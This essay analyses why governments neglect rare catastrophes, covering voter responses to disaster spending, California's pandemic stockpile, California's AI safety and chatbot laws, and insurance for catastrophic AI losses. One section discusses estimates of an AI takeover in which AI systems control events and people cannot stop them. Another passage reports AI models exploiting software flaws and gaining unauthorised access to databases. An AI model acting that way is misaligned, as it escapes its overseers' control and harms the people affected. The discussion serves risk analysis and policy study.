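Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that short terms explain why voters fail to reward disaster preparedness, although they called voters myopic. Voters gave no more credit for preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, as they should have if the problem were that results came too late. They also responded about as much to relief from earlier in a term as to relief in the year before the election. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it was spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness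 money went to individuals, so nobody can tell from these data whether voters would reward preparedness money paid to them directly.

### Whether voters oppose prevention

The voting results are less clear than they look because so little was spent on preparedness. In the three years before the 2000 election, preparedness spending came to $1.59 per person, compared with $34.50 for relief. In a county with those averages, Healy and Malhotra's estimates imply that another dollar of relief per person would win about 0.013 percentage points of the vote. The 95 percent interval for another dollar of preparedness extends up to about 0.022 points. Voters may therefore reward a dollar of preparedness as much as a dollar of relief, though the central estimate does not suggest that they do.

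Counties that had voted more heavily for the president's party received more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for the previous vote, but an administration might also have favoured places where it was becoming more popular for other reasons. Relief does not always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the government sent more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party lost heavily in the next two national elections. Most news coverage had been about the slow and disorganised rescue. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but respond much more to what those officials do about it.

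A more basic objection is that people can want something without noticing who provided it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked 2,932 Americans which kind of spending the government should put first. Of these, 69 percent chose prevention and 20 percent chose relief. Participants also said how likely they would be to vote for an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

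These participants knew exactly what the governor had done, which real voters rarely do. They also judged all four versions of the governor in turn, so some may have given the answer that sounded wiser. To check the survey against real votes, Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures that dealt only with disaster preparedness. Between 1990 and 2022, legislatures put 11 of these on general election ballots, and voters approved nine (82 percent), compared with about 75 percent of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Eleven measures are too few to show that prevention is unusually popular, and politicians may have waited for a good moment to propose them. California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control in 2006, the year after Katrina. Still, the results don't fit well with the idea that voters refuse to pay for prevention.

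Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a survey of more than 2,500 Americans by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino that had similar results. Gilens and colleagues report that the median participant, asked to divide $100 million between the two purposes, gave 48 percent to preparedness. People who had lived through a disaster supported preparedness no more than others did. This differs from the flood insurance results, but those concerned people insuring their own houses rather than supporting a public programme.

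In Malawi, by contrast, voters in an experiment rewarded relief more than preparedness. Hartmann, in *Do Voters Prefer Relief Over Preparedness?*, suggests that they value preparedness as much as relief when it works but expect it to fail more often. That worry would be reasonable where governments have a poor record, and better evidence could change it.

Politicians may also misread the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, found that Americans were equally interested in preparedness and relief. The 2035 Initiative's summary of that research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, says legislators typically think people care more about relief. An official who believes this has no reason to publicise preparedness, so voters do not hear about it and cannot reward it.

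One federal programme suggests that publicity helps politicians gain votes from disaster preparation. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for Project Impact, which involved local businesses and residents in preparing for disasters. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percent better in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra warn that something else about the counties could explain the difference. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. People credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

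### A 1 percent danger and a four-year term

Most of the disasters in these studies are common. In 95 percent of cases, a county had at least one event that did $50,000 or more of damage in the three years before an election. Preparedness could therefore often help before the next vote, so short terms are a poor explanation for its neglect, though they matter more for rare disasters.

If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of striking each year, the chance that it strikes during a four-year term is 1 − 0.99^4, or 3.9 percent. An incumbent who funds protection against it has a 96.1 percent chance of leaving office or facing re-election before the protection is needed.

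| | No disaster during the term (96.1%) | Disaster during the term (3.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| The incumbent paid for prevention | Voters see the cost and no benefit | Voters see the cost and a small amount of damage |
| The incumbent did not pay | Voters see money saved | Voters see heavy damage, followed by relief |

Successful prevention can look like waste whether or not disaster strikes. A flood wall seems unnecessary if no flood comes. If one does come and the wall holds, people see an undamaged town and have to imagine it under water to know what their money bought. Disaster relief is easier to judge because people can compare their bank balance before and after the cheque.

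Suppose that paying for the wall loses the incumbent's party 0.1 percentage points of the vote, and that the party would gain 1 point if the wall held back a flood. The chance of a flood in one term is 3.9 percent, so the expected gain is 0.039 points, less than half the loss. Even if the wall is excellent value for the town, the incumbent would have to stay in office for 11 years before the chance of a flood passed 10 percent and the wall became worth building on political grounds.

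This assumes that politicians care only about votes. Some also care about their reputation after leaving office, or simply about the town.

### California's emergency stockpile

California bought protection against a pandemic and then stopped paying to maintain it. In 2006, when scientists feared that H5N1 bird flu might begin to spread easily between people, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger asked for $400 million to prepare for health emergencies, according to the California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006). The state bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals for $18.3 million, as California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports, along with ventilators, masks and other supplies. Schwarzenegger was running for re-election that year, so an upcoming election does not always stop a politician from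 spending on a disaster that has not happened.

By 2011 the state had a new governor, Jerry Brown, and a $26 billion deficit. The State of California's *Emergency Medical Services Authority* (2011), part of the 2011–12 budget, lists a saving of $1.7 million from no longer storing and maintaining the hospitals. In an interview with the Center for Public Integrity, a reporter who investigated the stockpile said that the whole reserve had cost more than $200 million to set up, and that the cuts saved about $5.8 million a year. That is about 0.02 percent of the deficit. The state gave away about 2,400 ventilators and stopped paying to store other supplies. UCSF, a university in San Francisco, found warehouse space for two sets of equipment that the state might otherwise have thrown out (UCSF, 2012).

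Brown served two terms and left office in January 2019, about a year before covid reached California. The state then released 21 million masks, some past their expiry date, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu*. The hospitals were still of some use. ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service on health emergencies, quotes a California official who says many hospitals used the tents to expand their emergency departments.

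A rough calculation suggests that the cut was a mistake. Even if the reserve had been worth only its $200 million purchase price in a pandemic, storing it for $5.8 million a year would have paid off if pandemics came more often than once every 34 years. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. However, supplies expire, and $5.8 million may not have covered replacing them, so a working reserve probably cost more. Brown also had to find savings, and people would have felt any other cut immediately.

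In this case the state found it easier to buy the equipment than to keep it. A governor can announce three new hospitals while bird flu is in the news, but paying the storage bill five years later attracts attention only if the payments stop. After covid the state built up a much larger stock. By 2024 it faced another deficit and was planning to cut nearly $40 million over four years from a $175 million stockpile budget. This cut is easier to defend, because the state still held 26 million more masks than its own guideline recommended.

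### The 2022 Act and the RAND assessment

Congress has occasionally acted on rare catastrophes without a disaster to prompt it. In December 2022 it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The Act covers events that could set back human civilisation worldwide. It required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA to assess these risks and report to Congress within a year, and then every ten years. They also had to add a strategy for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and test it in an exercise.

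RAND, a research organisation, carried out the first assessment and published it in October 2024. It covered asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change and AI. RAND concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably continue to grow over the next decade.

The Act passed less than three years after covid emerged, and the pandemic probably made the subject easier to raise. But covid was no reason to study supervolcanoes or asteroids. Winning votes is not an obvious motive either, since Rob Portman, one of the two senators who introduced the bill, was about to retire.

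The Act made specific officials responsible for assessing these dangers together, on a schedule longer than two presidential terms. It provided no money for prevention and put no limits on AI developers, laboratories or anyone else whose work might cause a catastrophe. A president who reads the assessment learns more about the risks, but reducing them is as politically difficult as before. The Act is good evidence that short terms do not stop Congress from studying rare catastrophes, but weak evidence about whether Congress will pay to prevent them.

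### Takeover warnings and the cost of slowing AI

Short terms could explain more or less of the neglect of AI risk, depending on which estimate of the risk an official believes. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe over ten years, at a constant rate, means a 4.1 percent chance (1 − 0.9^0.4) in a four-year term. That is almost the same as for the 1 percent flood, so an official who believes this estimate has almost the same incentive to leave the problem to a successor.

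Paul Christiano gave a much shorter timescale in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, once led the US government's AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in control and people could not stop them. He thought many people would probably die. If development continued as fast as possible, he put the chance at "something like a coin flip", and he hoped governments would intervene to lower it. In an interview published a few days later (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the coming year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them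 down much.

The table converts these estimates to different periods, assuming that each rate stays constant.

| Estimate | One year | Two-year House term | Four-year presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% over ten years | 1.0% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 10% over one year | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| 50% over three years | 21% | 37% | 60% |

The current US president leaves office in January 2029, about 26 months after the lectures. House members elected in November 2026 also leave then unless they are reelected. If the chance of a takeover within three years is 50 percent and the risk is constant over that time, the chance of a takeover by January 2029 is 39 percent. Christiano thinks much of the risk comes later in the three years, so the constant rate probably overstates the danger in the first year.

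Officials who believe Christiano can't assume that the danger will arrive after they leave office. They would also be among its victims, which is rarely true of a governor who cuts a stockpile. Short terms therefore don't explain inaction well among officials who believe him. Believing him is hard, though. If an official thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that he is right about the coin flip, and otherwise no danger, the risk over three years falls to 5 percent. The official may then ignore it more because of doubt than because of a short term.

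Politicians would still struggle to get credit for prevention even if the danger were only a year away. If a government slowed AI down and no takeover followed, its critics could say that none had ever been likely. Voters would find it even harder to judge whether the slowdown had helped than to judge a flood wall, because they have seen floods elsewhere but have never seen an AI takeover.

Slowing AI would also immediately reduce companies' sales and make people wait longer for useful products. The companies are organised and can lobby, but the people a slowdown might save do not know who they are. Christiano expects that slowing down during very rapid progress would be "very costly and painful", partly because someone might steal the systems, or the methods for building them, while their developers held them back. He wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can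 protect them, and said "I think they should stop that right now", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

Invented numbers help to compare these explanations. Suppose that slowing AI would lose the president's party 3 percentage points at the next election, and that preventing a takeover would win it 10, which is generous because voters would not see the takeover that was prevented. With a 4.1 percent chance of a takeover during the term, the expected gain is 0.4 points. Doubling the term to eight years raises the gain only to 0.8 points, so the slowdown still loses votes. A president who believes in the coin flip would expect to gain 6 points over four years, which makes the slowdown worthwhile. The slowdown is also worthwhile if it loses the party less than 0.4 points, even for a president who accepts the lower estimate.

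On these numbers, doubt about the danger and the immediate cost of acting matter more than the length of the term. The same is probably true of a real slowdown of AI, where the cost would be large and experts disagree about the risk. Cost explains the neglect of cheap precautions less well. California gave up its reserve to save $5.8 million a year, and better security at AI companies would cost far less than halting their research. If governments do not require even that, the expense of slowing AI cannot fully explain their inaction.

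## California's AI laws and the missing constituency

An affected constituency is an identifiable group that has suffered harm, or expects to, and organises to demand action. Governments may neglect rare catastrophes partly because no such group exists. Three bills that reached California's governor in 2024 and 2025 offer a test of this explanation. Two dealt with AI catastrophes, which had no victims, and the third with chatbots that some parents blamed for their children's deaths.

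### Why possible victims rarely organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people who share an interest often do nothing about it, because each gets the benefit whether or not they help. The problem is worst in large groups, where one person's contribution makes little difference. A few companies with millions of dollars each at stake find it much easier to work together.

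Suppose a safety law would lower every Californian's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. At $7 million per life, this is worth $3,500 to each of the state's 39 million residents, or about $137 billion in all. A $10 million campaign to pass the law would be a bargain for them as a group. But a resident who gives $100 contributes a hundred-thousandth of the budget, and if that raises the chance of success by the same fraction, the resident's expected benefit is 3.5 cents. By contrast, a company that would have to spend $50 million to comply would gain from spending $10 million against the law if that raised the chance of defeating it by more than 20 percentage points.

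On these numbers, selfish residents would not organise even if they all believed in the danger. The example exaggerates the difficulty, because real people give to causes without expecting a personal return, but they usually have to hear about the cause first. In 1991 the political scientist Peter May wrote of "policies without publics", meaning fields that interest hardly anyone but technical specialists. Officials in such a field hear mostly from experts and whoever would pay for the policy.

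A disaster can change this. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events: sudden, visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997) he compared how Congress responded to several kinds of disaster. Environmental groups were ready with demands when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year after a long deadlock. There was no comparable group of advocates for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, though few ordinary residents joined them. If Birkland is right, a disaster affects policy most when someone is already prepared to use it, and experts can sometimes take the place of an organised public.

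People alive now could organise against an AI catastrophe by voting, donating and testifying, but people not yet born depend on others to speak for them. Their absence matters most for human extinction, where most of the possible loss may lie in the future. It explains much less about California's bills, which defined catastrophe by deaths and damage that would mostly affect people alive at the time. In the example above, the benefit to living Californians alone was more than 10,000 times the cost of the campaign.

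### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco (not the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener), introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down completely, and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon or damage of more than $500 million. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. The bill would also have created a state board to oversee the rules. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence, according to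 an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

No one presented themselves as a victim at the hearing on 18 June 2024, which CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024) transcribes. The two main witnesses in favour came from groups that sponsored the bill. Sneha Revanur, aged 19, led the youth movement Encode Justice and spoke for the generation that would "soon inherit" the future that AI companies were shaping. Ari Kagan, of Economic Security California Action, said that current models did not pose the risks the bill addressed but the next generation might, and that the state should not wait for an "AI Chernobyl". The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, as did a speaker from a small San Diego company that forecasts weather for farmers. The speaker admitted that the bill would not cover the company's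 model, but feared that the costs would be passed on to it.

Jacqui Irwin, a member of the committee, asked what harm there would be in waiting. Senator Wiener answered that lawmakers had waited on data privacy and social media until the damage was done. He had no AI catastrophe to point to, so he had to draw on the victims of other technologies.

Outside the hearing, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did whistleblowers who had worked at OpenAI. According to LAist, more than 130 startup founders signed a letter against it, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li opposed it. KQED reported that Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, objected to making startups hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, replied that many eminent scientists took the risks seriously.

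Senator Wiener also softened the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that after he adopted several of Anthropic's suggestions, the company became more supportive and said the benefits "likely outweigh the costs". One of the August changes limited developers' responsibility to harms that their models had caused or materially enabled. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

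Newsom (2024) explained his decision in a letter to the state senate. He objected mainly to the bill's threshold, which was based on cost and computing power. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. He also feared that the bill would restrict innovation that served the public good. He objected that it took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules that could adapt to a technology "still in its infancy" and that were based on empirical evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He added that federal and state agencies were already working on guidance and studying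 the risks.

None of these reasons concerns the absence of victims. Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem, and agreed with Senator Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He also accepted that California might need to regulate alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to separate from the rarity of the danger. He said he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days. An unprecedented catastrophe can't become a known risk in the same way until it happens, though laboratory tests and near-misses can provide some evidence. Newsom might also have had political reasons that he left out of his veto letter. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Many in the industry had lobbied against the bill.

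### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Fei-Fei Li was one of the group's three leaders. Senator Wiener used the group's June 2025 report to write much of SB 53. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) describes the bill as tailored to win Newsom's support.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident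 to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone is in imminent danger. The law protects some whistleblowers, but it doesn't set a safety standard that models have to meet.

More than 50 organisations registered support with the Assembly committee, including Anthropic, labour unions, AI safety groups and several parents' groups. Nine business groups opposed the bill or wanted changes. At the hearing on 11 September 2025, the main witnesses in favour again came from Encode and Economic Security California Action, and a lobbyist for Anthropic spoke briefly in support. No bereaved family testified. When Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked for the worst scenario, Senator Wiener described weapons of mass destruction and attacks on banks or the electric grid. He then mentioned chatbots that had tried to get children to kill themselves. He said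 this was "catastrophic for that family" but might fall outside the bill, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

By then the bill had become much weaker. Lawmakers had removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only internally. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The final whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and exclude contractors.

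Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The first annual summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due on 1 January 2027, so the public has seen little of what the reporting rules have produced. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The law's supporters hope it will provide the evidence that Newsom found lacking in 2024. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports that some risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have become documented concerns. For example, AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Incidents like these may persuade lawmakers even if they don't create an organised group of victims.

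### SB 243 and Adam's Law

SB 243 concerned companion chatbots, which can act as a user's friend or romantic partner. State senator Steve Padilla wrote it after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide following an intense relationship with a chatbot. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, testified at several hearings and appeared with Padilla at a press conference. In August 2025 Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT.

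Companies that offer these chatbots now need a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for directing users at risk to crisis services. If they know a user is a child, they have to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the child at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

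Garcia's testimony did not protect the bill from the business groups that opposed it. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), changes in the Assembly significantly narrowed it and eliminated third-party audits. The final version also lacked an earlier ban on companies giving users rewards at unpredictable times to keep them chatting, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued would restrict free speech. The final analysis lists only three organisations in support and five against. Even so, the bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 1 and the Senate by 33 to 3, and Newsom signed it in October 2025.

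Lawmakers strengthened it within a year. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Raine. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say it is the only US law that requires companion chatbot companies to assess risks to children and undergo independent child-safety audits. By default, children can use a chatbot for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the parents. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the law.

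### Victims or lighter duties

California's AI bills seem to give mixed support to the missing-constituency explanation. SB 1047 failed without any victims to campaign for it, while SB 243 passed with a grieving mother behind it. But SB 53 also had no catastrophe victims behind it, and it passed after its duties became lighter. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom also vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or causing certain other harms. He wrote that its broad restrictions might lead to a total ban on children using these products.

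| Bill | Identifiable victims | Main demands on companies | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No | Prevent critical harm, hire auditors | Vetoed, 2024 |
| AB 1064 | Yes | Keep potentially harmful chatbots from children | Vetoed, 2025 |
| SB 53 | No | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Signed, 2025 |
| SB 243 | Yes | Add notices and suicide-prevention procedures | Signed, 2025 |

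Newsom signed the two lighter bills and vetoed the two stricter ones, whether or not there were victims. Four bills and one governor are too few to prove a rule, but in these cases how strict a bill's duties were predicts his decision better than whether there were victims.

SB 53's penalties are much lighter than SB 1047's would have been. Under SB 1047, penalties could have reached at least $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, and $30 million for a repeat offence. SB 53 limits them to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Anthropic told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other leading companies already followed. It also argued that without the law, competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety. A company that already publishes its plans therefore has a commercial reason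 to want its rivals to do the same. Shen and Lim report in *Landmark laws for AI transparency* that OpenAI and Meta gave the law softer support.

The events of 2026 give more support to the missing-constituency explanation. SB 53 and SB 243 had both lost their independent audit requirements in 2025. Adam's Law then made audits compulsory for companion chatbots. Newsom also signed SB 813, which covers AI safety in general. It creates a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models, but companies can choose whether to use them. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, linked it to the warnings about AI that had reached the public that week. OpenAI supported both laws, so its support alone doesn't explain why Adam's Law was stricter. Victims may not have decided whether a first bill became law, but they may have helped get lawmakers to return to the subject and ask for more.

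Even that conclusion is uncertain, because a child's death provides evidence as well as an advocate. Garcia could tell lawmakers what had happened to her son, and reporters could describe a harm that readers could easily imagine, whereas SB 1047's witnesses could offer only forecasts. Lawmakers may have responded more to the proof of harm, or to a vivid example, than to pressure from an organised group. Garcia lived in Florida, so her influence on California's lawmakers can't have come from her own vote. Protecting children is also popular, and limits on chatbots for children affect less of a company's business than limits on its most powerful models would.

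### Advocates and money in place of victims

SB 53's supporters included groups that worry about AI catastrophes on other people's behalf. Some have rich donors, which is one way around Olson's problem, since one person who cares enough can pay for a campaign that benefits millions. Fortune (2024) reported that the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, received money from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. Encode says it also helped rally opposition to a federal proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years.

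Between SB 1047 and SB 53, these groups wrote bills, found experts and kept returning to the legislature after a defeat, much as the scientists and engineers in Birkland's study did for earthquakes. But opponents can question their motives more easily than a bereaved parent's. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, publicly mocked SB 1047's supporters for their links to effective altruism. Advocates also failed to save SB 53's audits, even though their side had several times as many organisations as their opponents'.

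Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state rules on AI, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state races. The same month, Anthropic said it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

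These donors fit Olson's account well, because each has a lot of money at stake in government decisions. They also show that the side favouring regulation includes more than charities and volunteers. But that side's dependence on an AI company is a weakness, since Anthropic might stop donating if stricter rules threatened its own business, a conflict of interest that a group of victims would not have.

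### Neighbours against data centres

People sometimes organise before a disaster happens. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water supplies and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (November 2026).

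Many of these voters were trying to stop a building that did not yet exist, so an affected constituency can form around expected harm. They had several advantages over the possible victims of an AI catastrophe. They knew which site the company wanted and who lived near it. They already received electricity bills and could imagine paying more, and neighbours who opposed the project could easily find one another. Each voter in a town of 5,000 also has far more influence over the result than one Californian has over a state law.

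The results don't show that Americans everywhere oppose data centres, because residents are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where opposition is already strong. Some residents may also support AI as long as the data centres are somewhere else. But the industry's losses show that a well-funded campaign can lose to a group of neighbours who expect to pay for a project themselves.

This kind of opposition may do little to prevent a catastrophe. A town that blocks a data centre keeps its water and avoids the noise, even if the company builds the same centre in the next county. But the danger from a powerful AI model would be almost the same wherever the company trained it. A town that gave up jobs and tax revenue to slow AI down would bear that loss alone, while sharing any added safety with the rest of the world.

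## Liability and insurance for losses nobody could pay

Courts can reach an AI company wherever it trains its models, while a local vote may not. But a lawsuit can't make the company pay for harm that costs more than everything it owns. Wiener called this problem underdeterrence. Those responsible have too little incentive to prevent a loss because they would be bailed out, unable to pay or destroyed.

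### Where a company's liability stops growing

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe each year, *L* the loss and *W* the most the company could pay. Society's expected loss is *p* × *L*, but the company's expected liability is only

*p* × min(*L*, *W*),

where min(*L*, *W*) is whichever amount is smaller. The table assumes a 1 percent annual chance and a company that could pay $1 trillion. For extinction, it values 8 billion lives at $7 million each.

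| Loss | Society's expected loss per year | Company's expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
| Human extinction | $560 trillion | $0 |

Suppose a precaution costs $20 billion a year and halves the chance of the $100 trillion catastrophe. It saves society $500 billion a year but saves the company only $5 billion, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

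A company that expects the government to cover half its liability has even less reason to act, because the $10 billion it would have to pay falls to $5 billion. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout points out that governments can't credibly promise to let an essential industry collapse. But he also notes that a disaster might lead to harsh regulation instead of a bailout. If humanity went extinct, even a rich company would pay nothing, because no court or claimant would survive.

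The same problem arises with smaller losses. Trout cites studies of environmental damage, including damage from oil drilling, that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for an accident. Requiring them to buy insurance can help, because the insurer charges for the expected loss every year, before anything goes wrong, and can charge careful companies less.

### Nuclear accidents and the Price-Anderson Act

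The United States has used this approach for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not cover a major accident alone. The Act required operators to carry insurance and limited their liability.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe three layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million of damage, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion, where its liability ends. The government is responsible for the third layer, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate victims for any damage beyond the first two. If an accident did $200 billion of damage, the first two layers would cover about 7 percent of it.

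The cap gives operators less reason to prevent the worst accidents. The second layer also does little to charge careless operators more than careful ones. Operators pay into it only after an accident, and the $13 billion is split across the country's 95 or so reactors, at about $140 million each, regardless of which one failed. The Act may also have increased the total risk by making it possible to build more reactors.

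Insurers, however, seem to have taken the danger seriously. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the real rate.

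Yet the Three Mile Island accident happened at a plant that already had this insurance. Operators had shared liability for one another's accidents since 1975, but only after this accident did they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, to cover their own losses. Trout considers the result an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself, though federal regulators could also revoke an operator's licence. Their delay in organising suggests that shared liability alone may not prevent a catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

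### What insurers offered AI companies

In 2025 and 2026 many insurers were trying to reduce their exposure to AI. Ordinary business policies that did not mention AI covered much of the risk, so insurers had taken it on without charging for it. From January 2026, US insurers could use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Several large insurers filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such forms. A few specialists sold policies for AI failures such as invented answers and leaked data, but these paid at most $50 million, which is one two-millionth of a $100 trillion loss.

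Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. They normally rely on many customers whose accidents are unrelated, but three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses of AI, so a fault in one model could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also need to be able to estimate a loss and to know its maximum, and human extinction has no known maximum loss. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) includes both requirements among its criteria for an insurable risk.

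Trout and colleagues think policies covering billions of dollars are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on safety standards. For larger catastrophes, they suggest layers of coverage like those of the Price-Anderson Act, with a mutual insurer for AI developers and, above that, the government. In return, the government could demand better security or charge premiums. Three of the authors, including Trout, work for a company that sells AI insurance and certification, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

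### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout expects that developers will not buy enough insurance for catastrophes unless governments make them. He proposes requiring the few most advanced developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. At a premium of 10 percent, which is very high for insurance, this cover would cost $200 million a year.

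He would prefer the developers to form a mutual insurer. It could refuse to cover a company that skipped basic precautions, and could pay for safety research that benefits all its members. If the developers failed to form one, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main problem, contrary to his own earlier work and that of Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. He asked whether developers could survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, but many startups could not. Anthropic was a doubtful case when it was worth about $60 billion. It was later worth much more, though its value would presumably fall sharply after a catastrophe.

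His conclusion holds for a $20 billion loss but not for much larger ones. Trout and colleagues put the direct health costs of covid at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. If someone used AI to engineer a pandemic on that scale, no developer could pay for the losses.

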